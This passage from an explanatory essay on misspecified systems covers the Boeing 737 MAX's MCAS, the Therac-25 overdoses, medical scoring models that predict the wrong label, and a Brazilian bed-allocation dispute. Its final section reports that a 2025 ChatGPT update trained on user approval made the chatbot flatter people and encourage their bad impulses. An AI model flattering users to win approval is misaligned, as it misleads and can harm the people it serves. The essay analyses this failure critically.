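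The multiplication is correct if the two events are independent. But Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, points out on his blog satcom.guru that dividing the hazardous limit of 1 in 10 million by 1 in 1,000 allows the software to malfunction once in 10,000 hours. That is ten times as often as Boeing allowed for the less severe version of the same failure.

An international panel of regulators said this was not a standard industry approach. An FAA safety engineer told Gates that engineers calculating the risk of an engine failing in icy conditions assume there will be ice, because sooner or later there will be. Boeing replied that it had used an accepted method.

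### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. At its usual rate of 0.27° per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 0.8° in that time. If the pilots take ten seconds to respond, MCAS moves it the full 2.5°, about three times as far, before they begin to correct it.

On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, so by that measure he reacted faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds, and he took eight seconds to use them at the second activation. KNKT calls this delay understandable because he was reacting to the force on the column and had already countered it.

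On earlier Boeing airliners, pulling the column would have stopped the stabilizer. satcom.guru argues that the assumption about pilots had worked for 60 years because of this cutout, and that Boeing kept the assumption after removing the cutout. This seems to me the best explanation of how experienced engineers got the rating so wrong.

The problem was also harder to recognise than Boeing expected. A runaway stabilizer normally moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped, responded to the trim switches and then started again. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. Meanwhile, the pilots were running a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control.

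The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of their manual because it worked automatically and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and the FAA agreed. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing made this request within hours of approving the stronger version of MCAS, and that the FAA officials who granted it did not know about the change (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing says it briefed the FAA about the expansion several times. Both accounts can be true, since KNKT found that Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff but had not updated the safety document that the FAA's flight-control specialists relied on.

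Boeing also had direct evidence against its assumption from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee's staff found this finding in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, which it was not required to do. One slow response does not show how most pilots would react, but test pilots usually know an aircraft better than airline crews do, so this one was a good reason to run more tests.

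### Where the investigators put the weight

KNKT lists nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash without ranking them. The first five concern the aircraft: Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the decision that a single sensor was acceptable, the reliance on that sensor, the missing guidance for pilots, and an alert that did not work. The next two concern the sensor's miscalibration, which neither the repair shop nor the mechanics who installed the sensor detected. The last two are the incomplete log entry from the previous flight and the crew's difficulty managing the emergency, including weaknesses in flying and communication that had already appeared in training.

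The alert should have told pilots that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing intended it as standard equipment, but the software activated it only on planes with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Unlike MCAS, the alert malfunctioned in the strict sense.

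The NTSB focused on certification. It found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly without clearly instructing them to test the effect of multiple alerts. It recommended that the FAA require this assessment for other airliners as well as the MAX. Boeing's assumptions were standard in the industry, which makes its choices easier to understand but suggests that other aircraft may not have been adequately assessed either.

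The House committee's staff gave much more weight to commercial pressure and weak oversight. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

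The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the committee's staff found several cases where those employees did not pass on safety concerns. One of these employees had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The chief project engineer, who approved the stronger version of MCAS in 2016, told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

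One party's staff wrote this report, and its language is harsher than an accident investigator's. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with the managers involved, and it is the best source on Boeing's motives. It also shows that Boeing's own written requirements ruled out any "objectionable interaction" between MCAS and the pilots' flying, and said the system must not get in the way of pulling out of a dive. The finished system violated both requirements, so it was misspecified by Boeing's own standard.

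Boeing maintained in its December 2018 slides that there had been no violation of the certification process. That may be largely correct. KNKT agrees that relying on one sensor met all certification requirements, given the rating of "major", although a manufacturer can follow every rule and still get the rating wrong.

### The Ethiopian investigation

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022. The bureau concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected that the bureau had neglected the crew's performance. It argued that a crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event properly with the procedures available at the time. France's accident investigators, who also took part in the investigation,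 raised similar concerns about the crew.

The crew had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the plane's high speed probably made the trim wheel very hard to turn by hand. This supports the NTSB's argument that the crew's actions mattered. It also shows how difficult the procedure was, since the pilots had to restore the trim and control their speed, with the stick shaker running, before the cutout switches could help.

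The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical fault, whereas the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The cause matters for maintenance and manufacturing, but much less for judging MCAS, which would have acted on the false reading either way. Neither side disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down.

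### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to return in November 2020. The agency required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure. The table pairs the main changes the FAA describes with the assumptions behind the original design.

| Original design | Assumption behind it | Change |
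|---|---|---|
| MCAS read one sensor | Pilots would counter any false activation | It compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| It could activate again five seconds after pilots trimmed | Pilots would retrim fully each time | It activates once, then resets only after the angle of attack has fallen |
| Each command moved the stabilizer further, whatever its position | Pulling the column would always be enough | It stops while the column can still control the aircraft |
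| Manuals and training left MCAS out | Existing procedures and training were sufficient | Eight new or revised procedures, and training on MCAS |
| The sensor alert depended on an optional display | The alert worked on every aircraft | It works on every aircraft |
| Some rare computer faults could also move the stabilizer | Pilots would react in time | The two flight computers check each other's commands and shut off erroneous ones |
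| A repair could leave a sensor miscalibrated | Existing checks would catch the error | Repairs end with an independent check, and airlines had to test every aircraft's sensors before it flew again |

Comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS off in both crashes, since their readings differed by about 21° and 59°. Two readings are not enough to determine which sensor is wrong, so the software keeps MCAS off when they differ widely. This is safe because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, which the FAA kept only because the plane would otherwise break the rules on how the controls must feel. The other changes limit the damage if the comparison fails, for instance because both sensors are wrong by a similar amount.

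Boeing already had this solution before the crashes. A system with the same name on its 767 tanker for the US Air Force compared two sensors, and Boeing had cited the tanker in arguing that MCAS was not new. According to Gates, when reporters later asked why the airliner lacked the second sensor, Boeing answered that the two systems had little in common except the acronym.

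## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine and had installed 11 of them in Canada and the United States. Unlike Boeing's MCAS, which did what its designers had specified, the Therac-25 had programming errors that let it fire a beam nobody had asked for.

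No official body formally investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The standard account is Leveson and Turner (1993), *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which draws on lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the three fatal overdoses, the evidence that the software was at fault is nearly as good as an official finding. A hospital physicist reproduced the error behind two of them, and AECL found a flaw in the code that explains the third. For the other three overdoses, the software's role is inferred from similar injuries.

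| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
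| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Quick editing |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in later tests | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Quick editing |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April | Counter |

A normal treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

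The machine accelerated electrons and either aimed them at shallow tumours or fired them at a target to make X-rays, which reach deeper. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a cone-shaped filter called a flattener absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the target and flattener into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp helped staff line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the X-ray current would reach a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

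### Why nobody believed the patients

The woman in Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers answered three days later that it could not.

Operators had good reason to ignore the machine's warnings. It stopped often, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most stops were only "treatment pauses", which the operator could end by pressing P. In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and showed that it had delivered no dose, so the operator pressed P, then pressed it again after each of the next three stops.

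The displayed dose was too low because the beam overwhelmed the detectors. At the first Tyler overdose, the console showed 6 units out of the 202 requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The operator pressed P to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him.

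After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When staff in Yakima reported a patient's strange striped burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it had investigated the Hamilton injury only months before. The Marietta patient had also sued, but AECL said it did not receive the lawsuit until March 1986. The Yakima hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had ruled out the machine. They had X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burn.

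After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. They suggested an electrical problem, but independent engineers found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and it fatally overdosed another patient four days later.

### The error after quick editing

The same operator had treated both Tyler patients, and she remembered exactly what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out that the overdose occurred only if she edited the prescription quickly. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence from AECL's description of the code:

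1. The operator types "x" for X-rays by mistake, confirms the other entries and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software marks the prescription as complete.
2. A setup routine loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over.
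4. The setup routine should detect the edit and start again. But it looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off after the first of several delays. It misses the later edit and keeps the X-ray settings.
5. A separate routine reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The screen shows the corrected prescription and "beam ready". The operator turns on the beam, which has the wrong settings for the equipment in its path.

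Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first. The software apparently did not check whether the beam settings matched the turntable position. Experienced operators were more likely to cause the accident because they could finish the edit in time.

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or its dangers.

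### The counter that returned to zero

In Yakima in 1987, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then used the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The software was supposed to block the beam until the turntable was in place.

The software checked the turntable only if a variable called Class3 was not zero. A routine that ran several hundred times during setup added 1 to Class3 on every pass, instead of simply setting it to 1. The variable occupied one byte of memory, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator gave the "set" command when Class3 was zero, so the software skipped the check and the beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

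If the command were equally likely to coincide with any pass, one attempt in 256 would hit the gap, and a tester would need about 177 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault may have been rarer than this, because other conditions also had to hold. AECL repaired it by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value.

### Malfunctions inside a poor design

Both errors were malfunctions in the strict sense. The Tyler operator had requested an ordinary dose of electrons, and the machine delivered something else. The turntable check was meant to prevent what happened in Yakima. Nobody at AECL wanted a safety check that lapsed on every 256th pass, whereas Boeing's engineers had specified that MCAS could activate repeatedly. An FDA reviewer found little sign of a written software specification, so this judgement is based on the code's evident purpose, which is hardly in doubt.

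AECL designed the machine to let operators resume treatment with one key after a dose fault, up to five times, and this feature worked as intended. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to make such faults end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the limit to three. Ending the treatment would have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst, although the first burst may already have been enough to kill him.

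Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle a situation. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) makes the stronger claim that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements. The Therac-25 is therefore a well-known but unrepresentative example of how software causes deaths.

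### What AECL removed and what it trusted

AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were existing accelerators with a computer added for convenience. They could run without it and kept their hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from firing in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the safety hardware. Uber similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and Boeing disabled the control-column cutout while MCAS was active.

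The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error that killed two people in Texas, but its interlocks kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler deaths, the physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings.

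The interlocks had also hidden the error. One programmer had built the Therac-25's software over several years from Therac-6 code begun in 1972, with some routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines. The old code had hurt nobody, but this was partly because of hardware that the new machine lacked. The Therac-25's own record was misleading too. Leveson points out that its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so it was reliable but not safe. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives another example, Ariane 5, which failed on a test flight in 1996 with control software reused from Ariane 4.

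AECL's 1983 hazard analysis could not have caught the software errors that killed patients, because it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. It still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Boeing made a different mistake, counting sensor failures but misjudging their consequences.

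### Would better code have been enough?

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs would not have made the machine safe, because complex software always contains another one. They identify the basic mistakes as poor software engineering and relying on software for safety. In *Software is Infrastructure* (2025), Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues instead argue that preventing software failures depends mainly on more careful checking, especially formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a program will behave.

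Better review and testing might have caught both known errors in the Therac-25's software, and both needed only short repairs. A careful reviewer might well have questioned a safety flag that kept counting upwards. AECL had done little testing of the software separately from the machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The Chicago students repeatedly triggered the editing error without trying to. Letting beginners use a Therac-25 for a few weeks with no patient in the room would have had a good chance of exposing it.

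Leveson thinks that standard testing and verification would most likely not have found the known errors, because the design was so hard to test. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this view. It used simple mathematical models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 to check one rule, that the flattener must be in place whenever an X-ray beam fires. Both models passed when the operator followed the normal workflow, but only the Therac-25 model failed when the operator could go back and change the mode.

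They then repaired the model in software alone, by making the terminal ignore the keyboard until the turntable was in position. The repaired Therac-25 tolerated as many departures from the workflow as the Therac-20 with its interlocks, so software could in principle have done the interlocks' job. But the model covers only one rule and leaves out the counter, and its dangerous edit goes from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the edit in Tyler. The researchers also knew which mistake to look for. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead had language models suggest plausible departures, then checked the design against them. The Therac-25 was one of their three test cases, but it is a weak test of whether the method can anticipate mistakes, because the models' training data probably included accounts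 of the machine.

Events after the Tyler accidents support Leveson and Turner. Finding the editing error did not help anyone find the counter error. By February 1987, the FDA knew of two more hazards: some editing keys could start the beam, and the software could silently replace a low prescribed dose with a preset value. A consultant later inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy. He found no faulty path but could not vouch for the code with much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Nobody has identified the errors behind the 1985 overdoses.

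Hardware safeguards also had to check for the right fault. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant and Canada's regulator both urged AECL to install an independent sensor for the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one until after the last overdose. The sensor could have detected that the turntable was in the mirror position in Yakima. It might not have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable was in the correct position for the edited prescription and the beam settings were wrong.

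AECL's plan after the Tyler accidents included a circuit that would stop the beam after one abnormally strong pulse, whatever the software did. The existing protection waited for three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the planned changes, drawn up before anyone knew about the counter error, would have prevented the 1987 overdose if the company had installed them in time.

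Better coding and testing would probably have prevented the three deaths, but they could not have shown that the machine was safe. In the summer of 1987, the FDA approved its return to routine use only with corrected software and with hardware that could stop the beam independently of the software. Ed Miller, the FDA official who had handled the case, wrote that year that he could not be certain every software problem had been found. He was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe even if a software problem remained.

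## Medical scoring models that predict the wrong quantity

Hospitals use scoring software to decide whom to admit, who gets extra nursing and who receives an organ. Patients can die if the software ranks them too low for the care they need. Unlike the Therac-25, whose beam burned patients, a wrong score leaves no physical damage for an engineer to examine.

Developers usually train a scoring model on past records to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. The label is part of the specification, so choosing one that differs from the medical aim misspecifies the task. The model can then predict its label very accurately and still put the wrong patients first.

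### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015) describe the project and reanalyse its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results. About 11% of the patients died.

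The most accurate model was a neural network. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, did so 77% of the time.

Another of the project's models produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

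Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the recorded death rate, and ten times as many records would only make that estimate more precise. But the decision to send someone home depends on the 20%, which cannot be estimated from the records if hospitals hardly ever sent such patients home.

The researchers could not see how the neural network reached its predictions, but it had trained on the same data and had probably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma. According to Caruana and colleagues, they worried more that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, so the project chose logistic regression for use with patients. But logistic regression got more pairs wrong than the network, so it would also send home some patients who needed a hospital.

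By 2015, using a readable model meant losing much less accuracy. Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact, and for some pairs of facts, so that a doctor can inspect each curve and change it. It ranked 86% of patient pairs correctly, about one point more than a random forest, a method whose reasoning is hard to read. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and it treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. A doctor could delete those effects. This works best for errors that look absurd to a doctor, who could easily miss a slightly wrong curve for a blood test.

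Nobody died, because the project's researchers rejected the network before any patient's care depended on it. The case counts as a near miss, though the network was not close to harming anyone. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous might also have overruled the score.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. They often use commercial scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

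The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the next year. Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because insurers already record it and sick people tend to need expensive care. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model therefore underestimated how sick they were, although race was not one of its inputs.

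The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Yet the later care of Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, so a regulator who checked only how well the model predicted costs would have found little wrong with it.

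Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The developer then confirmed the finding on data from about 3.7 million insured patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score.

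Changing the label helped so much because the model had been good at the task it was given. Whether that task was a mistake depends on the programme's purpose. An insurer that wants to reduce spending has a reason to predict costs, but a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients needs a measure of illness, and this hospital's programme had both aims.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not count deaths, and it would be hard to estimate them from the gap in illness, because a patient who misses out on the programme loses only its benefits, which may be small. Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial of a programme for very frequent hospital users in Camden, New Jersey, and about 62% of patients returned to hospital within six months whether or not they had been offered it. The Camden programme was more specialised than the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and the trial's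 main outcome was readmission. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every patient who missed a place became sicker or died as a result.

### Five years of credit for a new liver

A donated liver can plainly save a life, so the choice of who gets it has larger consequences. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. When a liver from a brain-dead donor becomes available, the score ranks most of the adults on the national waiting list who could receive it. Patients in the most urgent category go ahead of them. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor:

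*Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant*

Both numbers come from statistical survival models, which estimate the probability that the patient is alive on each day of the five years. The sum of those probabilities is the expected number of days alive. A 90% chance of being alive on a given day adds 0.9 to the sum. Neither number can exceed the full five years, about 1,826 days.

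The calculation stops at five years, so a patient who would live for another 40 years with the liver gets no more credit than one who would live for six. Most recipients survive the first five years, so predicted survival with a transplant varies fairly little, and predicted survival without one determines much of the ranking. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar older patients, which lowers the younger patients' scores. The table gives an invented example.

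| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without it | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Score | 2.2 years (about 800 days) | 2.5 years (about 910 days) |
| Expected years of life in total, with the liver | 35 | 15 |
| Expected years of life in total, without it | 3 | 2 |
| Total years gained | 32 | 13 |

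The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years from it.

Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) criticise the cap on these grounds in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The cap alone would not exclude them so completely. A 30-year-old predicted to die within weeks without a transplant would gain nearly five years by the formula and score close to the maximum. How often young patients receive such a prediction depends on how heavily the model weights age when estimating survival without a transplant.

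Attia and colleagues (2023) reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that the models could predict longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. This resembles the asthma pattern and may have a similar origin, since doctors select and treat the cancer patients on the waiting list differently from the others.

NHSBT defends the scheme by its overall results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by its statisticians and clinical advisers (Allen and colleagues, 2024), reports that fewer patients died on the waiting list after the scheme began and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. The cap is also defensible, because predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, and counting whole lifetimes would push older patients down the list, which many people would consider unfair.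 The formula fits the aim of saving as many lives as possible over five years, and is misspecified only if NHSBT meant to give each liver to the person who would gain the most life.

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from models. The score is a prediction, and NHSBT chose it after simulating how alternative schemes would have allocated livers in the past. The deaths on the waiting list are observed, but other changes in donation and treatment also affect any comparison of deaths before and after 2018. None of these figures measure how many younger patients died because of the cap. Tuovinen's *Death by AI* includes a liver-ranking system in a survey of fatal incidents, but cautions that the role of AI is unclear in some cases in the same category. NHSBT was still using the score, with its five-year limit, when Narayanan and colleagues wrote about it in November 2024.

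### A death in Minas Gerais

In June 2026, a family in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais blamed an automated priority score for the death of Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist. This account comes from *Muerte de mujer en espera de UCI desata críticas* (2026), a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español of a June 11 report by the Brazilian news site G1. Molina had gallstones, and her condition worsened quickly. She waited about five days for an intensive care bed, and her family went to court to get one. On June 6 a bed became available in Oliveira, about 300 km away. A private plane took her there, and she died within hours. Her death certificate indicates septic shock.

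Molina's twin sister, who is also the family's lawyer, said the score did not reflect how ill Molina was, according to IBTimes UK. In *Woman's Death Blamed on Hospital's AI System*, Wilkins quotes the family's complaint that "doctors lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ill". The state health department answered that it had processed Molina's case immediately. Officials also denied a direct link between the software and her death and said doctors still made the medical decisions, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, a weak source for a Brazilian dispute.

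The system, Core, had replaced an older one, SUSfácil, on May 19. *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* and *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, both from the state's news agency, Agência Minas, describe how it works. Hospital staff fill in compulsory fields about each patient, and the software uses them to produce priority indicators and a first classification. Doctors who allocate the beds then reassess every request, considering how ill the patient is and which suitable beds are free.

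If the doctors always do this, a low score is only a starting point. It could still matter if, for example, it affects how soon a doctor looks at the request. The reassessment may also have been weaker in practice. According to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), the deputy health secretary acknowledged at a July 1 hearing in the state legislature that staff without a university-level qualification had done some work related to allocating beds. She said this was not the department's current practice.

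It is unclear whether the score used AI in any strong sense. In October 2025 the state said that the platform it was developing would allow the use of AI, according to Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, and in March 2026 the health secretary said that AI would help with triage and transfers. The agency's two June articles about the running system mention clinical protocols and priority indicators but not AI. A fixed formula could misjudge a patient just as a trained model could. Without the formula, outsiders cannot tell whether the score measured the wrong quantity or used old information. InternetUA reports that Molina's sister also said nobody had properly reviewed the indicators after the hospital updated Molina's medical data. If she is right, that would point to a malfunction or a mistake by staff, and the specification might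 have been fine.

Other problems with the new system could also have delayed her transfer. The city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on June 9, complaining that the state had not properly moved patient data from the old system and that patients were going to more distant cities. The city's health secretary said that more than 700 people had recently arrived outside the usual channels, according to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026). At the July hearing, a doctor who allocates beds said that some patients had gone to hospitals not equipped to treat them and that training had been inadequate. The state health council had recommended introducing the system gradually, starting in regions with less demand, but the department did not.

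The dispute also involves a second death. *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) reports that a mother of twins from the town of Mar de Espanha died while seeking a neurological intensive care bed. In a request for a public hearing, the city council (Câmara Municipal de Juiz de Fora, 2026) cites news reports linking the death of a patient from Mar de Espanha to problems with the new system. The request does not mention the patient's score.

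The state's strongest evidence is that deaths fell by 36% in the system's first month compared with the same month a year earlier. It also reports that the system handled more than 120,000 people that month and that average waits shortened. But daily requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500, so the two periods may cover different kinds of patients. The count may also miss people who reached a hospital outside the system. Prosecutors told the hearing that they could not get some figures, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a bed.

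The state's figures for the first days are less encouraging. Requests rose from 2,562 to 3,013 a day, while admissions rose only from 1,929 to 2,047, so the daily gap grew from 633 to 966. Some of that growth may come from better recording of requests that hospitals used to handle informally, but it could also mean that more people were waiting.

For now, the score's role in Molina's death is an allegation in the press. A record of her score over the five days and a list of the intensive care beds that became free, with the patients who got them, would help settle it.

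### Deaths that appear only in statistics

Even those records might not show whether an earlier bed would have saved her, because some patients die despite prompt treatment and others survive a long wait. Suppose that a bad ranking raises the risk of death among 1,000 seriously ill people from 10% to 11%. About 110 of them die instead of 100. All 110 death certificates list an ordinary medical cause, and without further information, the chance that the ranking caused any given death is about 1 in 11. Inquests into all 110 deaths could fail to identify any of the ten extra victims.

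A study would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a death rate of 11% from one of 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. A single hospital might take years to treat that many. The system in Minas Gerais handled four times the total for both groups in a month, but researchers would also need access to the scores and records of deaths, and a way to find groups of otherwise similar patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap in illness because they had each patient's score and medical records.

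Counting total deaths can also obscure the harm, because when livers or beds are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves another down. If a scoring rule saves 30 older patients but causes ten younger ones to die, deaths fall by 20, and the rule looks successful unless someone breaks the results down by age.

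## Chatbots and feeds trained on user approval

Chatbot developers want replies that help people, but it is far easier to record whether people liked them. Their choice is much like that of the company that used cost as a stand-in for illness. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over the training of ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their bad impulses. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits now blame chatbots for deaths and other harm. OpenAI has admitted the training mistake, but the claims about deaths remain allegations, and the best-known death happened before the faulty update.

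### How several rewards shape one chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

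Each signal has a weight, and the weights are also part of the specification. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the weights can determine whether the model is rewarded more for pointing out the user's share of the blame or for saying that the friend was entirely at fault. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
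| Approval score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
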